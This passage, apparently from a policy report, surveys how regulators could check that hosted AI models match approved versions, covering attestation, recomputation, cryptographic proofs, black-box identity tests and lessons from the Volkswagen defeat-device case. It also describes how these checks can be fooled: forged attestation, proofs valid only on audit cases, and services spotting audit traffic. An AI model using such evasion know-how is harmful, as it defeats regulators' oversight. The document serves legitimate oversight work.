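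The calculation depends on drawing servers at random from a complete list. If the provider chooses the servers, or the list omits a reseller's data centre, 149 matches show little about the servers outside the sample. An inspector could look for missing machines by comparing the list with purchase records and electricity use. The inspector should also spread the draws over time, because servers that match on one day may be running a new build a few days later.

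The inspector also cannot send 149 requests from one account instead of checking the 149 servers. Requests from one user may keep going to the same server, as they did in Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, so they are not independent samples.

### Remote attestation

If servers can prove which software they have loaded, an inspector no longer has to log in to them. Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware, does this automatically. It works in four steps:

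1. The server measures its software as it starts. Permanent code in a chip hashes the first program before running it, that program hashes the next, and so on up to the weights. The chip combines the hashes in a protected register. For each new hash *h*, it replaces the register's value *r* with H(*r* ∥ *h*), where H is the hash function and ∥ means joining the two values end to end. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
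2. The inspector sends a random number. The chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that is supposed never to leave the hardware. The random number shows that the statement is fresh and not a recording of an earlier one. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measured value with the one in the release record.
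4. The server ties the statement to the user's connection. The measured software creates an encryption key pair, and the chip includes the public key in the signed statement. The user's device encrypts its request with that key, so only the server that made the statement can read it.

Without the fourth step, an honest server could supply the statement while a different server answered the user. Measuring the weights need not take long. A server that hashes two gigabytes a second could hash the 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue in just over a minute, and it only has to do so when it loads the model.

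Attestation could cover the weights, tokeniser, prompt, serving software and filter, all of which the referral model's release record already identifies by hash. It could cover the temperature and reasoning effort indirectly, if the measured software rejects values outside the permitted range. The record would still rely on a declaration for the translation service, but the measured software could accept only editions of the medical database with the publisher's signature. If each hospital's computer refuses any server without a matching statement, a routing mistake leads to a rejected request instead of an answer from the wrong build.

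Running a model in a protected mode, which encrypts data and supports attestation, slows it modestly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The loss shrank as the chip handled more requests at once and longer inputs.

### Apple's public log

Since 2024, Apple has used attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a consumer service that handles requests too demanding for the AI on an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how the device encrypts each request only for particular servers whose attested software appears in a public log. The device does not send the data to a server whose software doesn't match.

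The log is append-only, so outsiders can detect it if Apple removes or rewrites an entry. Apple also promised to publish the software of every production build within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can examine what the measured value stands for. Without the software, nobody outside Apple could interpret the hashes in the log.

Apple built this system to protect privacy, and it can add a new build to the log at any time. A regulator could adapt the design to check for an approved version by having devices accept only entries that the regulator has also signed. A model that changes every two weeks would need 26 signatures a year. The regulator could sign immediately when a change falls within an authorised plan and hold back the others. It would also need an emergency procedure for urgent security patches, because hospitals could otherwise be left without a service while they wait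 for a signature.

Apple designs the chips, the server software and the devices that do the checking. Most providers would depend on another company's chips and would have to persuade their customers to install software that verifies the statements. Meta announced a comparable system for WhatsApp, Private Processing, in 2025, so the approach is not limited to companies that make their own phones.

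### What attestation can miss

Attestation shows which software a server loaded, not whether that software works. Like any comparison of hashes, it misses faults that the approved version already had. A server may also load approved software and then receive harmful instructions through a database that nobody measured.

The hardware is another weak point. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and forge attestation statements. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks. The provider or its cloud company already has physical access to the servers, which an outsider would have trouble getting. A regulator that distrusts the provider therefore cannot rely on attestation alone.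 It would also need some control over the building, such as seals on the servers, surprise visits or a data centre run by someone else.

Attestation can also cover test results. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed running the regulator's tests inside protected hardware, which then signs a statement linking the results to the exact model. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. This check would expose a substitution like Meta's with Llama 4. The tests can run without the auditor seeing the model's weights or the provider seeing the questions. The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

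### Recomputing a sample of answers

An inspector can also check answers after the system has given them. For each request, the provider logs the full input, the settings, the answer and the random seed, which is the number that determines the "random" choice of tokens. At the end of each day, the provider gives the regulator a hash of the log so it cannot edit the entries later. The inspector then picks some entries at random, runs them through the approved version on a trusted machine and compares the results.

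Even without tampering, however, two runs of the same model can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A busy server adds numbers in a different order from a quiet one, and the tiny difference that results can change one word of the model's answer, after which the rest diverges.

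*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that a model's answers can vary with the load on the server even when randomness is turned off. The researchers sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote parts of the serving software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. A provider might accept that delay for a medical product, but probably not for a free chatbot.

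The alternative is to tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares each token in the logged answer with the token that a trusted copy would have picked, given the same seed and preceding text. Nearly all tokens match when the provider runs the approved version, so a different model or setting is noticeable. Within 300 tokens, a short page of text, the method distinguished a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly. The provider does no extra computation and only has to use a known seed.

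Ong and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In their experiments, the fingerprint detected every change of model, prompt or numerical format, with no false alarms. Checking was much faster than generating the answer, because the inspector already has all the tokens and can process them all at once.

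The fleet calculation also applies to answers. If another build produced 2% of the answers and the comparison catches 90% of those, each randomly chosen answer has a 1.8% chance of exposing the problem. The inspector needs to check 165 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For a hospital that sends 5,000 letters a month, that is about 3% of the month's letters.

The main risk is that the provider's log does not match what users received. The inspector can reduce this risk by drawing the sample from the hospital's own records and then asking the provider for the matching log entries. A missing entry is a reason to investigate. The letters contain patients' details, so the inspector would have to work under medical confidentiality, perhaps on a sealed machine at the hospital. The check also requires somebody to have kept a working copy of the approved version.

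Recomputation covers the whole path from input to answer only if the log covers it too. If the log leaves out the documents that the system retrieved, the trusted copy cannot reproduce the answer, and the inspector will see a mismatch even when the system is running the approved version.

### Cryptographic proofs of an answer

A cryptographic proof lets the inspector check which model produced an answer without special hardware or a copy of the model. The provider publishes a commitment to the approved weights, a short value that binds it to those weights without revealing them. When it returns an answer, it also sends a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. Anyone can verify the proof, and in a zero-knowledge scheme they learn nothing else about the weights.

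Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. In a method that Freivalds published in 1977, the checker picks a random list of numbers *v* and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. The two always agree if *C* is right and will probably differ if it is wrong. Repeating the check with new random numbers makes a wrong *C* very unlikely to pass. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers, and the check takes about 50 million. Proof systems for AI use more elaborate versions of this idea, and also hide the weights and cover the steps between the matrix multiplications.

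Verifying a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), and the proof was under 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and its smallest version has only 124 million parameters, while the largest open models have a trillion or more.

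At 15 minutes each, proofs for 200 referral letters a day would take 50 hours of computing. The provider could instead prove its answers to five letters a day, picked at random by the regulator after the answers have gone out, which would take an hour and a quarter. Over 30 days, that would cover 150 letters, just enough for a 95% chance of catching a different build that answers 2% of the letters. Proving every answer remains impractical for a large chatbot, but sampling could realistically work for a small model in a high-risk product.

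Researchers have designed similar proofs to certify a property of the model, such as its accuracy, without revealing the weights or the training data. A regulator could use one to check continued compliance, but it has to examine whether the proof covers future patients as well as the cases used in the audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that most existing security definitions guarantee how a model behaves only on the fixed set of audit cases. In their experiments, a dishonest provider could use a mathematically sound proof to certify more than 99% accuracy on those cases for a model that scored below 30% on new cases of the same kind.

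Luck and colleagues give stricter definitions and a general protocol that provably meets them. A regulator using any of these methods can take a related precaution by having the provider commit to the model before anyone chooses the test cases, and by drawing new cases for every later check.

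## Testing a hosted model from outside

A regulator without access to the servers, or to signed statements and proofs from them, can still run a black-box test, which uses only the requests sent to a service and the answers it returns. Researchers have developed several such tests to check whether the answers come from the model the provider names. None of them measures whether the answers are correct or safe.

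Because answers are partly random, the regulator has to compare many from the service with many from the approved version.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Suppose a regulator asks the approved version to name a colour 100 times and gets "blue" 70 times and "red" 30 times. A year later, it makes the same request to the service 100 times and gets "blue" 55 times and "red" 45 times. The model may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

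A statistician starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same model. If so, the labels "approved" and "in service" are interchangeable. A computer can therefore shuffle all 200 answers, deal them into two groups of 100 and count the blues in each. Over thousands of shuffles, the two counts differ by 15 or more about 4% of the time, and that percentage is the p-value. If the regulator decided beforehand to raise an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, it would raise one here, but it would not if it had set the limit at 1%.

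The limit sets the false alarm rate, how often the test reports a mismatch when there is none. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference, so a service that passes a test with low power may still be running a different model. If the true share of blues has fallen from 70% to 55%, a test with 100 answers from each side and a 5% limit has a power of little more than one half. With 300 answers from each side, the power is above 95%. A stricter limit reduces false alarms but also reduces power, unless the regulator collects more answers.

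### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this kind of comparison to whole passages of text. Two 50-token answers are almost never identical, so counting identical answers, as with the colours, reveals little. They measured similarity by the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

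A tester can compare the service's answers with the approved version's by calculating (average similarity of two answers from the approved version) + (average similarity of two answers from the service) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each).

If the service runs the approved version, the terms cancel except for chance variation. In the colour example, similarity is 1 for the same colour and 0 for different ones. Two answers from the approved version agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the service with probability 0.505, and one from each with probability 0.52. The statistic is 0.58 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.045. Shuffling then shows how often chance alone produces a value that large.

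Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five open models that they had altered by using a coarser numerical format or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. They used 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt from each version of a model, with a false alarm rate of 5%. The median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

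In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, the network addresses at which customers reach a model. Nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models through these endpoints. Answers from 11 of them deviated from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed every test. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost at most a dollar. One of the researchers is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the team did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

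### A test based on ranks

Gao and colleagues' test needs several answers to each prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the service, but they also need a working copy of the approved model. The test runs as follows:

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots, and sends each one to the service once.
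2. The auditor runs each prompt 100 times on the approved copy.
3. The approved copy gives every answer a score. At each token, it ranks all possible next tokens by probability and notes the rank of the token that the answer contains. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high.
4. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If its score is higher than 30 of theirs, its position is 0.30. Random numbers break ties.
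5. If the service runs the approved model, the 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard check for evenness, the Cramér–von Mises test, gives the p-value. The auditor raises an alarm if it is below 5%.

If the positions cluster near 1, the service is producing words to which the approved model assigns low probability. If they cluster in the middle, its answers vary less than they should.

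Zhu and colleagues tested copies of three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the share of answers that came from an altered copy from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies. Since false alarms alone would produce 5%, the test hardly detected the change to 8 bits. It was much better at detecting hidden instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, with average rates of 86% to 90%.

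A test on a real service also showed that a trivial difference can cause an alarm. Gao and colleagues' statistic flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Gao and colleagues' statistic flagged the model in 21% of trials.

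### Tracking a service over time

A regulator can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, which does not require a copy of the model. If the regulator collects the first sample on the day of approval, a later difference suggests that the provider updated the service without announcing it. The regulator has to repeat the comparison often, so each run must use few resources.

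Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. Because the log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, they average them over a group of requests, compare the averages with those from another group, and judge the difference by shuffling requests between the groups. In experiments on altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

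Only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which ended one-token requests there.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the model's text output. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model picks the most probable token, and search for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Tiny rounding differences then determine which token is picked, so the unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

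The researchers record 50 answers to each of five such prompts at the start, then request three answers to each at every later check. If two tokens are equally likely, the unchanged model gives the same one in all three answers with probability 1/4. If the prompts are independent, this happens on all five with probability (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%, so seeing it is strong evidence of a change. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, and hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents a year per endpoint.

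Both methods can detect changes in the chips and serving software as well as in the model. That suits a regulator that wants to know about any change, but the regulator cannot tell from the alarm what changed.

### Fingerprints from random numbers and obscure facts

Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked four models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o mostly divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57. Bruckner collected answers from 165 models to ten such prompts, including ones for colours, animals and coin flips, in four languages. This took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.

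An auditor checks a service by comparing how often it and a trusted copy give each answer. Using all 40 combinations of request and language, Bruckner could set the threshold so that 7.3% of genuine models failed and 7.3% of impostors passed. Both rates rose to 9.5% with 16 combinations and 240 requests, and to 10.6% with eight combinations and about 120 requests. For regular use, a regulator would need a threshold that fails fewer genuine models, and would then miss more impostors. The test also excludes models that always reason before answering, because a different process then produces the first word.

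*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Every large model can give the height of Mount Everest, and none gives a consistent figure for a fact that is obscure enough. In between are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, and others often do not.

The auditor has the approved model propose such questions and keeps those it answers consistently under different settings. The auditor then asks them again to measure how often the model contradicts its earlier answers, and sets a cautious upper limit on that rate. The service fails if it disagrees with the stored answers more often than would be plausible at that limit. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 681 questions, and the model contradicted itself on 4.3% of them. For each of the other 15 models, they kept between 105 and 405 questions.

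The auditor needs only ordinary access to the service and to a trusted source of the same model. In the experiments, the method caught all 155 substitutions where the replacement model was cheaper or in the same price class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Sixteen tests are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the result would fit a true rate of up to 17%. A later round, on a larger set that included newly released models, added 28 tests without a false alarm.

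### Testing against everything the approval permits

The tests described so far mostly compare the service with one version of the model in one setup. A provider may run the model in several setups, with different chips, an 8-bit format or another hospital's name in the prompt, all within what the regulator approved. Each of these differences can change the answers, so a provider that has kept to its approval may still fail a test against a single setup.

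Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured the problem for services that write software. They ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allowed, including different system prompts, an 8-bit format, and reasoning switched on or off. Their own measurements led to false accusations in 68.6% of audits when they compared the service only with the default configuration, and in 1.4% when they compared it with all nine.

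Every earlier method they tried also raised false alarms. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues rejected the honest service in every audit with reasoning switched off. The test by Fang and colleagues had raised no false alarms in their own trials, which covered six combinations of instructions, temperature and added documents, but it rejected the honest service in 67.5% of audits in one of the model's reasoning settings. A method that is robust to the variations its designers considered can therefore still fail under others.

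When the audit compared models with the default configuration alone, increasing it from one batch of coding tasks to four raised the average false alarm rate on open models from 23.7% to 37.0%. The configurations did differ, and a larger sample makes a difference easier to detect, whether or not the approval allows it.

A regulator that tolerates small differences in behaviour can miss forbidden changes to a model. Lu and colleagues found that some permitted changes altered the model's behaviour more than forbidden ones did. On their scale, three permitted configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered copies of the weights were 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A tolerance wide enough to clear an honest provider missed all three altered copies.

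It is better to test the service against each permitted configuration separately and raise an alarm only if it fails every comparison. If the provider is running permitted configuration 4, the comparison with that configuration fails at most 5% of the time, so the whole test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues had already done this on a small scale by accepting both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama.

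Lu and colleagues also combine several kinds of evidence, such as the model's behaviour on coding tasks and its answers to separate questions. The evidence must all match a single permitted configuration, because otherwise a substitute could pass by resembling one configuration in its coding and another in its answers. They tested the method on eight claimed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using 44 models in total. For the seven other than Qwen3.5-27B, the measured false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 7.1%, so it sometimes exceeded the 5% target. On average, the method separated genuine services from substitutes almost perfectly. It requires trustworthy reference results for every permitted configuration, from the published weights or the developer's own service.

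Coding services have no official list of permitted configurations, so Lu and colleagues had to assemble one. In an approval scheme, the release record would supply it. The record for the model that reads referral letters allows only high reasoning effort, so a provider that switched reasoning off would be in breach and the alarm would be correct. The same record allows 64 combinations of chip and server load, not counting temperature settings. The regulator could group combinations that give indistinguishable answers and keep one reference for each group. But a different model can more easily resemble a permitted configuration when there are more of them, so narrower ranges in the record make the test more powerful.

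### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send a fraction of requests to another model, either to save money or by mistake, as in Anthropic's routing fault of 2025. Suppose 5% of requests go to another model, and each of its answers can be identified with probability 0.2, for instance because it contains a word the approved model would almost never produce. Each request then detects the other model with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so 299 independent requests give a 95% chance of at least one detection, the same as when 1% of servers run another build.

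This calculation assumes no false alarms. If even 0.5% of the approved model's answers looked suspicious, 299 requests to a service running that model would produce at least one suspicious answer 78% of the time. The regulator would then have to raise an alarm only when the number of suspicious answers exceeded a threshold, which takes more requests.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a count. The auditor sees only the text of the service's answers but has a working copy of the approved model. The auditor uses the copy to measure how improbable each answer is, compared with the answers the copy would be expected to produce. The auditor then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. This removes most of the shift caused by legitimate differences in settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less improbable. Answers from another model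 remain as individual outliers.

The researchers ran 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, found the number of outliers that each exceeded only 5% of the time, and set the threshold at the highest of these numbers. The developer of one of the models applied a penalty that discourages repeated words. When the researchers left such penalties out of the configurations, their test wrongly flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. With the penalties included, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest endpoints they tested, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B.

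With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes of computing on one chip. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, adapted to the same set of configurations, never detected the main substitute at that rate.

The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. When it supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it in 33% to 42% of audits that used short answers. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected it in at most 7% of audits, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because silent updates are usually between closely related versions. To detect partial substitution 95% of the time, Fang and colleagues needed two rounds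 of questions and a substitute that answered 15% to 34% of requests if it was a budget model, or 22% to 55% if it was in the same class.

The requests must also cover the right subjects, since a filter may change only the answers about cybersecurity.

### False alarms in daily testing

A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time may be acceptable for a single audit. A regulator that runs it every day will get about 18 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. If it tests 200 such services every day, it will average ten false alarms a day.

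Most alarms would then be false. A 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, even a test that never missed a change would produce about 20 false alarms for each true one. To avoid this, they reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

A regulator could instead repeat the test with fresh requests after every alarm and act only if the second test fails too. If the two results are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25% a day, or about one a year. Repeating the test also reduces the power to detect real changes, since a test that detects a given change 80% of the time will do so twice in a row only 64% of the time. This matters little for a lasting change, because the chance of missing it three days in a row is below 5%.

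Repeating the test does not help when the regulator's references omit a permitted configuration. Every repeat will fail for the same reason until the regulator adds that configuration.

### How often hosted models differ from their claims

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama endpoints with Meta's published weights, summer 2024 | 11 of 31 deviated |
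| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Endpoints with themselves, hourly for over four months | 37 suspected changes, on 29 of 189 endpoints |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Endpoints with themselves, daily for 23 days | 8 of 53 changed |
| Bruckner | Pairs of providers offering the same model, 2026 | 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than some pairs of different models |
| Fang and colleagues | Models on six resale platforms with trusted sources, 2026 | 7 of 28 deviated |

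These results show that differences are common, but the shares can't be averaged into one rate because the researchers used different tests and thresholds and focused on places where customers have most reason to worry. Of the 37 suspected changes in 2025, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which many companies can host. The same study found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. All five studies examined programming interfaces, so they would have missed changes like the 2026 ones in Claude Code.

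Results from the resale platforms gave some evidence that price matters. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. Fang and colleagues flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on only one.

Providers rarely confirm that they have changed a model. In 2025, the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One of the eight changes found in 2026 has a public explanation. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion, so an application that still used the old name would have received answers from the new model.

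### What a regulator needs

A regulator needs a baseline to compare the service with, and for most of these tests it has to collect that baseline while the approved version is still available.

| Test | What to keep from the approved version | Size of one check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | About ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts | 200 to 250 requests |
| Zhu and colleagues | A working copy | 100 requests |
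| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Log-probabilities from repeated one-token requests | 10 to 24 requests |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 50 answers to each of five prompts | 15 requests |
| Bruckner | Repeated one-word answers to each question | 120 to 240 requests for a shorter version |
| Fang and colleagues | One stable answer to each question | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request |
| Mei and colleagues | A working copy | 200 requests |
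| Lu and colleagues | Results of coding tasks in every permitted configuration | One or more batches of tasks |

Stored answers take up almost no space and do not reveal the weights. But they limit the regulator to the prompts it chose at approval, whereas a working copy lets it use new prompts for each test. The release record for the referral model already includes answers to 2,000 letters. To use Gao and colleagues' test, the regulator would also need to store about ten answers to each of a few dozen letters, for every group of permitted configurations.

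None of these tests is reliable if the provider can recognise the regulator's requests and use the approved model only for them. The regulator should therefore send its requests from several ordinary customer accounts, through the same application that customers use and through every reseller.

If the provider cooperates, the regulator can have a mark built into the service beforehand. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put this mark in the short summaries of reasoning that some services show next to their answers. A trusted auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the summaries use those words slightly more often. The auditor can later count the words without access to the servers. This checks only the summary, since a provider could generate the answer with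 a different model.

### What a positive result proves

If the regulator has chosen its references and threshold properly, a positive result is evidence that the service's answers differ from those of every permitted configuration by more than chance would plausibly explain. The p-value is not the probability that the provider has switched models, because that also depends on how common such switches are. Most alarms in the daily example were false for this reason.

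The result also does not show what changed, whether anyone intended the change, or whether the answers got worse. Bruckner lists updated weights, an approved change of numerical format and caching as possible innocent causes. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the size of a deviation and the change in a model's score on programming problems. A positive result still gives the regulator good reason to request the provider's deployment log for that day, where the cause should be visible.

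A test that finds no difference is weaker evidence than one that finds a difference, and its value depends on how well the test can detect the change in question. The rank-based test would probably have passed a service that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. A test may also confirm the model but miss the component that matters most. The paper *the name is not the model* documents a case in which safety behaviour depended on the software around the model, in the particular backend that a model name led to. Comparing answers with a reference could have confirmed the weights without revealing this. The paper covers one name on one routing service, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

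## Retesting products already in service

Identity tests don't show whether a product in service still meets its requirements. A regulator has to test that directly, whatever software the product is running. Vehicle authorities have done much more of this testing since 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars could detect an emissions test. The cars matched their approved type but polluted far more on the road than the law allowed.

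### Official retests of cars

The European Union's Regulation 2018/858 allows the authority that approves vehicles and the one that checks them afterwards to belong to the same organisation, but they must work independently. Article 8 requires each country's market surveillance authority to carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 motor vehicles newly registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. If an authority carries out more than five tests, emissions tests must make up at least 20% of its required minimum. A country with two million new registrations in one year must therefore carry out at least 50 tests the next, including at least ten on emissions.

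Buyers registered about 10.6 million new cars in the EU in 2024, which implies at least 265 tests across the bloc. That is too few to cover every variant on sale. When choosing which vehicles to test, the authorities must take account of risk, substantiated complaints and the results of recognised outside testers.

The European Commission also runs its own tests under Article 9. If it hires a technical service, it may not use the one that did the original approval tests, because that service would have little reason to look for its own mistakes. The Commission can select new vehicles from the manufacturer or borrow registered ones with the owner's consent. Borrowed vehicles are better evidence because the manufacturer cannot prepare them. The manufacturer must give the Commission every setting needed to reproduce the approval test. The Commission must publish its findings with the manufacturer's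 name.

Article 13(10) gives outside testers access to similar data if they have adequate facilities and a legitimate interest in public safety or environmental protection. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/163* (2022) sets out the details. Outside results can prompt an official investigation, but under Article 5(2) only tests by or for the authorities count in deciding whether a vehicle complies.

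Article 5(2) also treats a vehicle as non-compliant if the authorities cannot reproduce the information in the manufacturer's application. An AI regulator could usefully copy this rule. A provider that submitted a score like the one Meta advertised for Llama 4 Maverick would then be in breach as soon as the regulator failed to reproduce it with the released version.

Medical device law has no such quota. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires national authorities to check devices on the market, with laboratory tests on samples where appropriate, but lets them set the number. The FDA relies mainly on inspections and on reports from manufacturers and hospitals.

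### In-service emissions tests

Car emissions have their own retesting procedure, partly because exhaust gets dirtier as parts wear out. Under the EU's Euro 6 rules, testers look for cars in normal use that are between six months and five years old and have covered between 15,000 and 100,000 km. They check each car's history first, so that an owner's neglect does not count against the manufacturer.

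Testers begin with three cars of the same emissions family and compare the number of failures with a table to decide whether to pass the family, fail it or test another car. Three cars without a failure are enough for a pass, and the sample never exceeds ten cars.

This keeps costs down, but a sample of three reliably reveals only widespread faults. If one car in five exceeds the limit, three cars chosen at random will all pass 51% of the time. A fault that the manufacturer has designed into every car should appear in the first one tested, if the test triggers it.

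### The Volkswagen case

In the US, car makers certify safety themselves, but they need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a model. Volkswagen got certificates for its diesel cars based on laboratory tests, in which a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit. California's Air Resources Board tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, and both passed.

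Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. The Californian regulator tested updated cars and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that the software could recognise a test. According to the EPA, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It applied full emissions control only when these matched the laboratory procedure. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

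No comparison with the approved version would have caught this, because the cars on the road ran the same software as the cars in the approval tests. The software hashes would have matched, and the cars would have passed the approval test again. The researchers exposed the problem by measuring the same pollutant in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road, so the road test was not simply too hard.

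### What changed, and what the newer tests find

EU law had banned "defeat devices", the legal term for such strategies, in emissions systems since 2007, except to protect the engine. After the scandal, the EU added an on-road emissions test to the approval of new types. Regulation 2018/858 followed in September 2020. According to European Energy Innovation's *New rules on cleaner and safer cars now apply across Europe*, the Commission gained the power to test cars after sale, order recalls across the whole EU and fine offenders up to €30,000 per car.

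Article 13(5) of the regulation extends the ban beyond emissions. A manufacturer may not design a vehicle, system or component to alter its performance during tests in such a way that it breaks the rules in normal operation.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed tests to find such strategies and checked that they worked by trying them on cars already known to contain one. *Contribution to the EU market surveillance* (Clairotte, Valverde Morales and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot that applied the Commission's guidance on defeat devices to 15 vehicles. JRC's *Contribution to the EU market surveillance* describes a further round, in which the centre measured 19 vehicles in the laboratory and on the road in a wide range of driving conditions.

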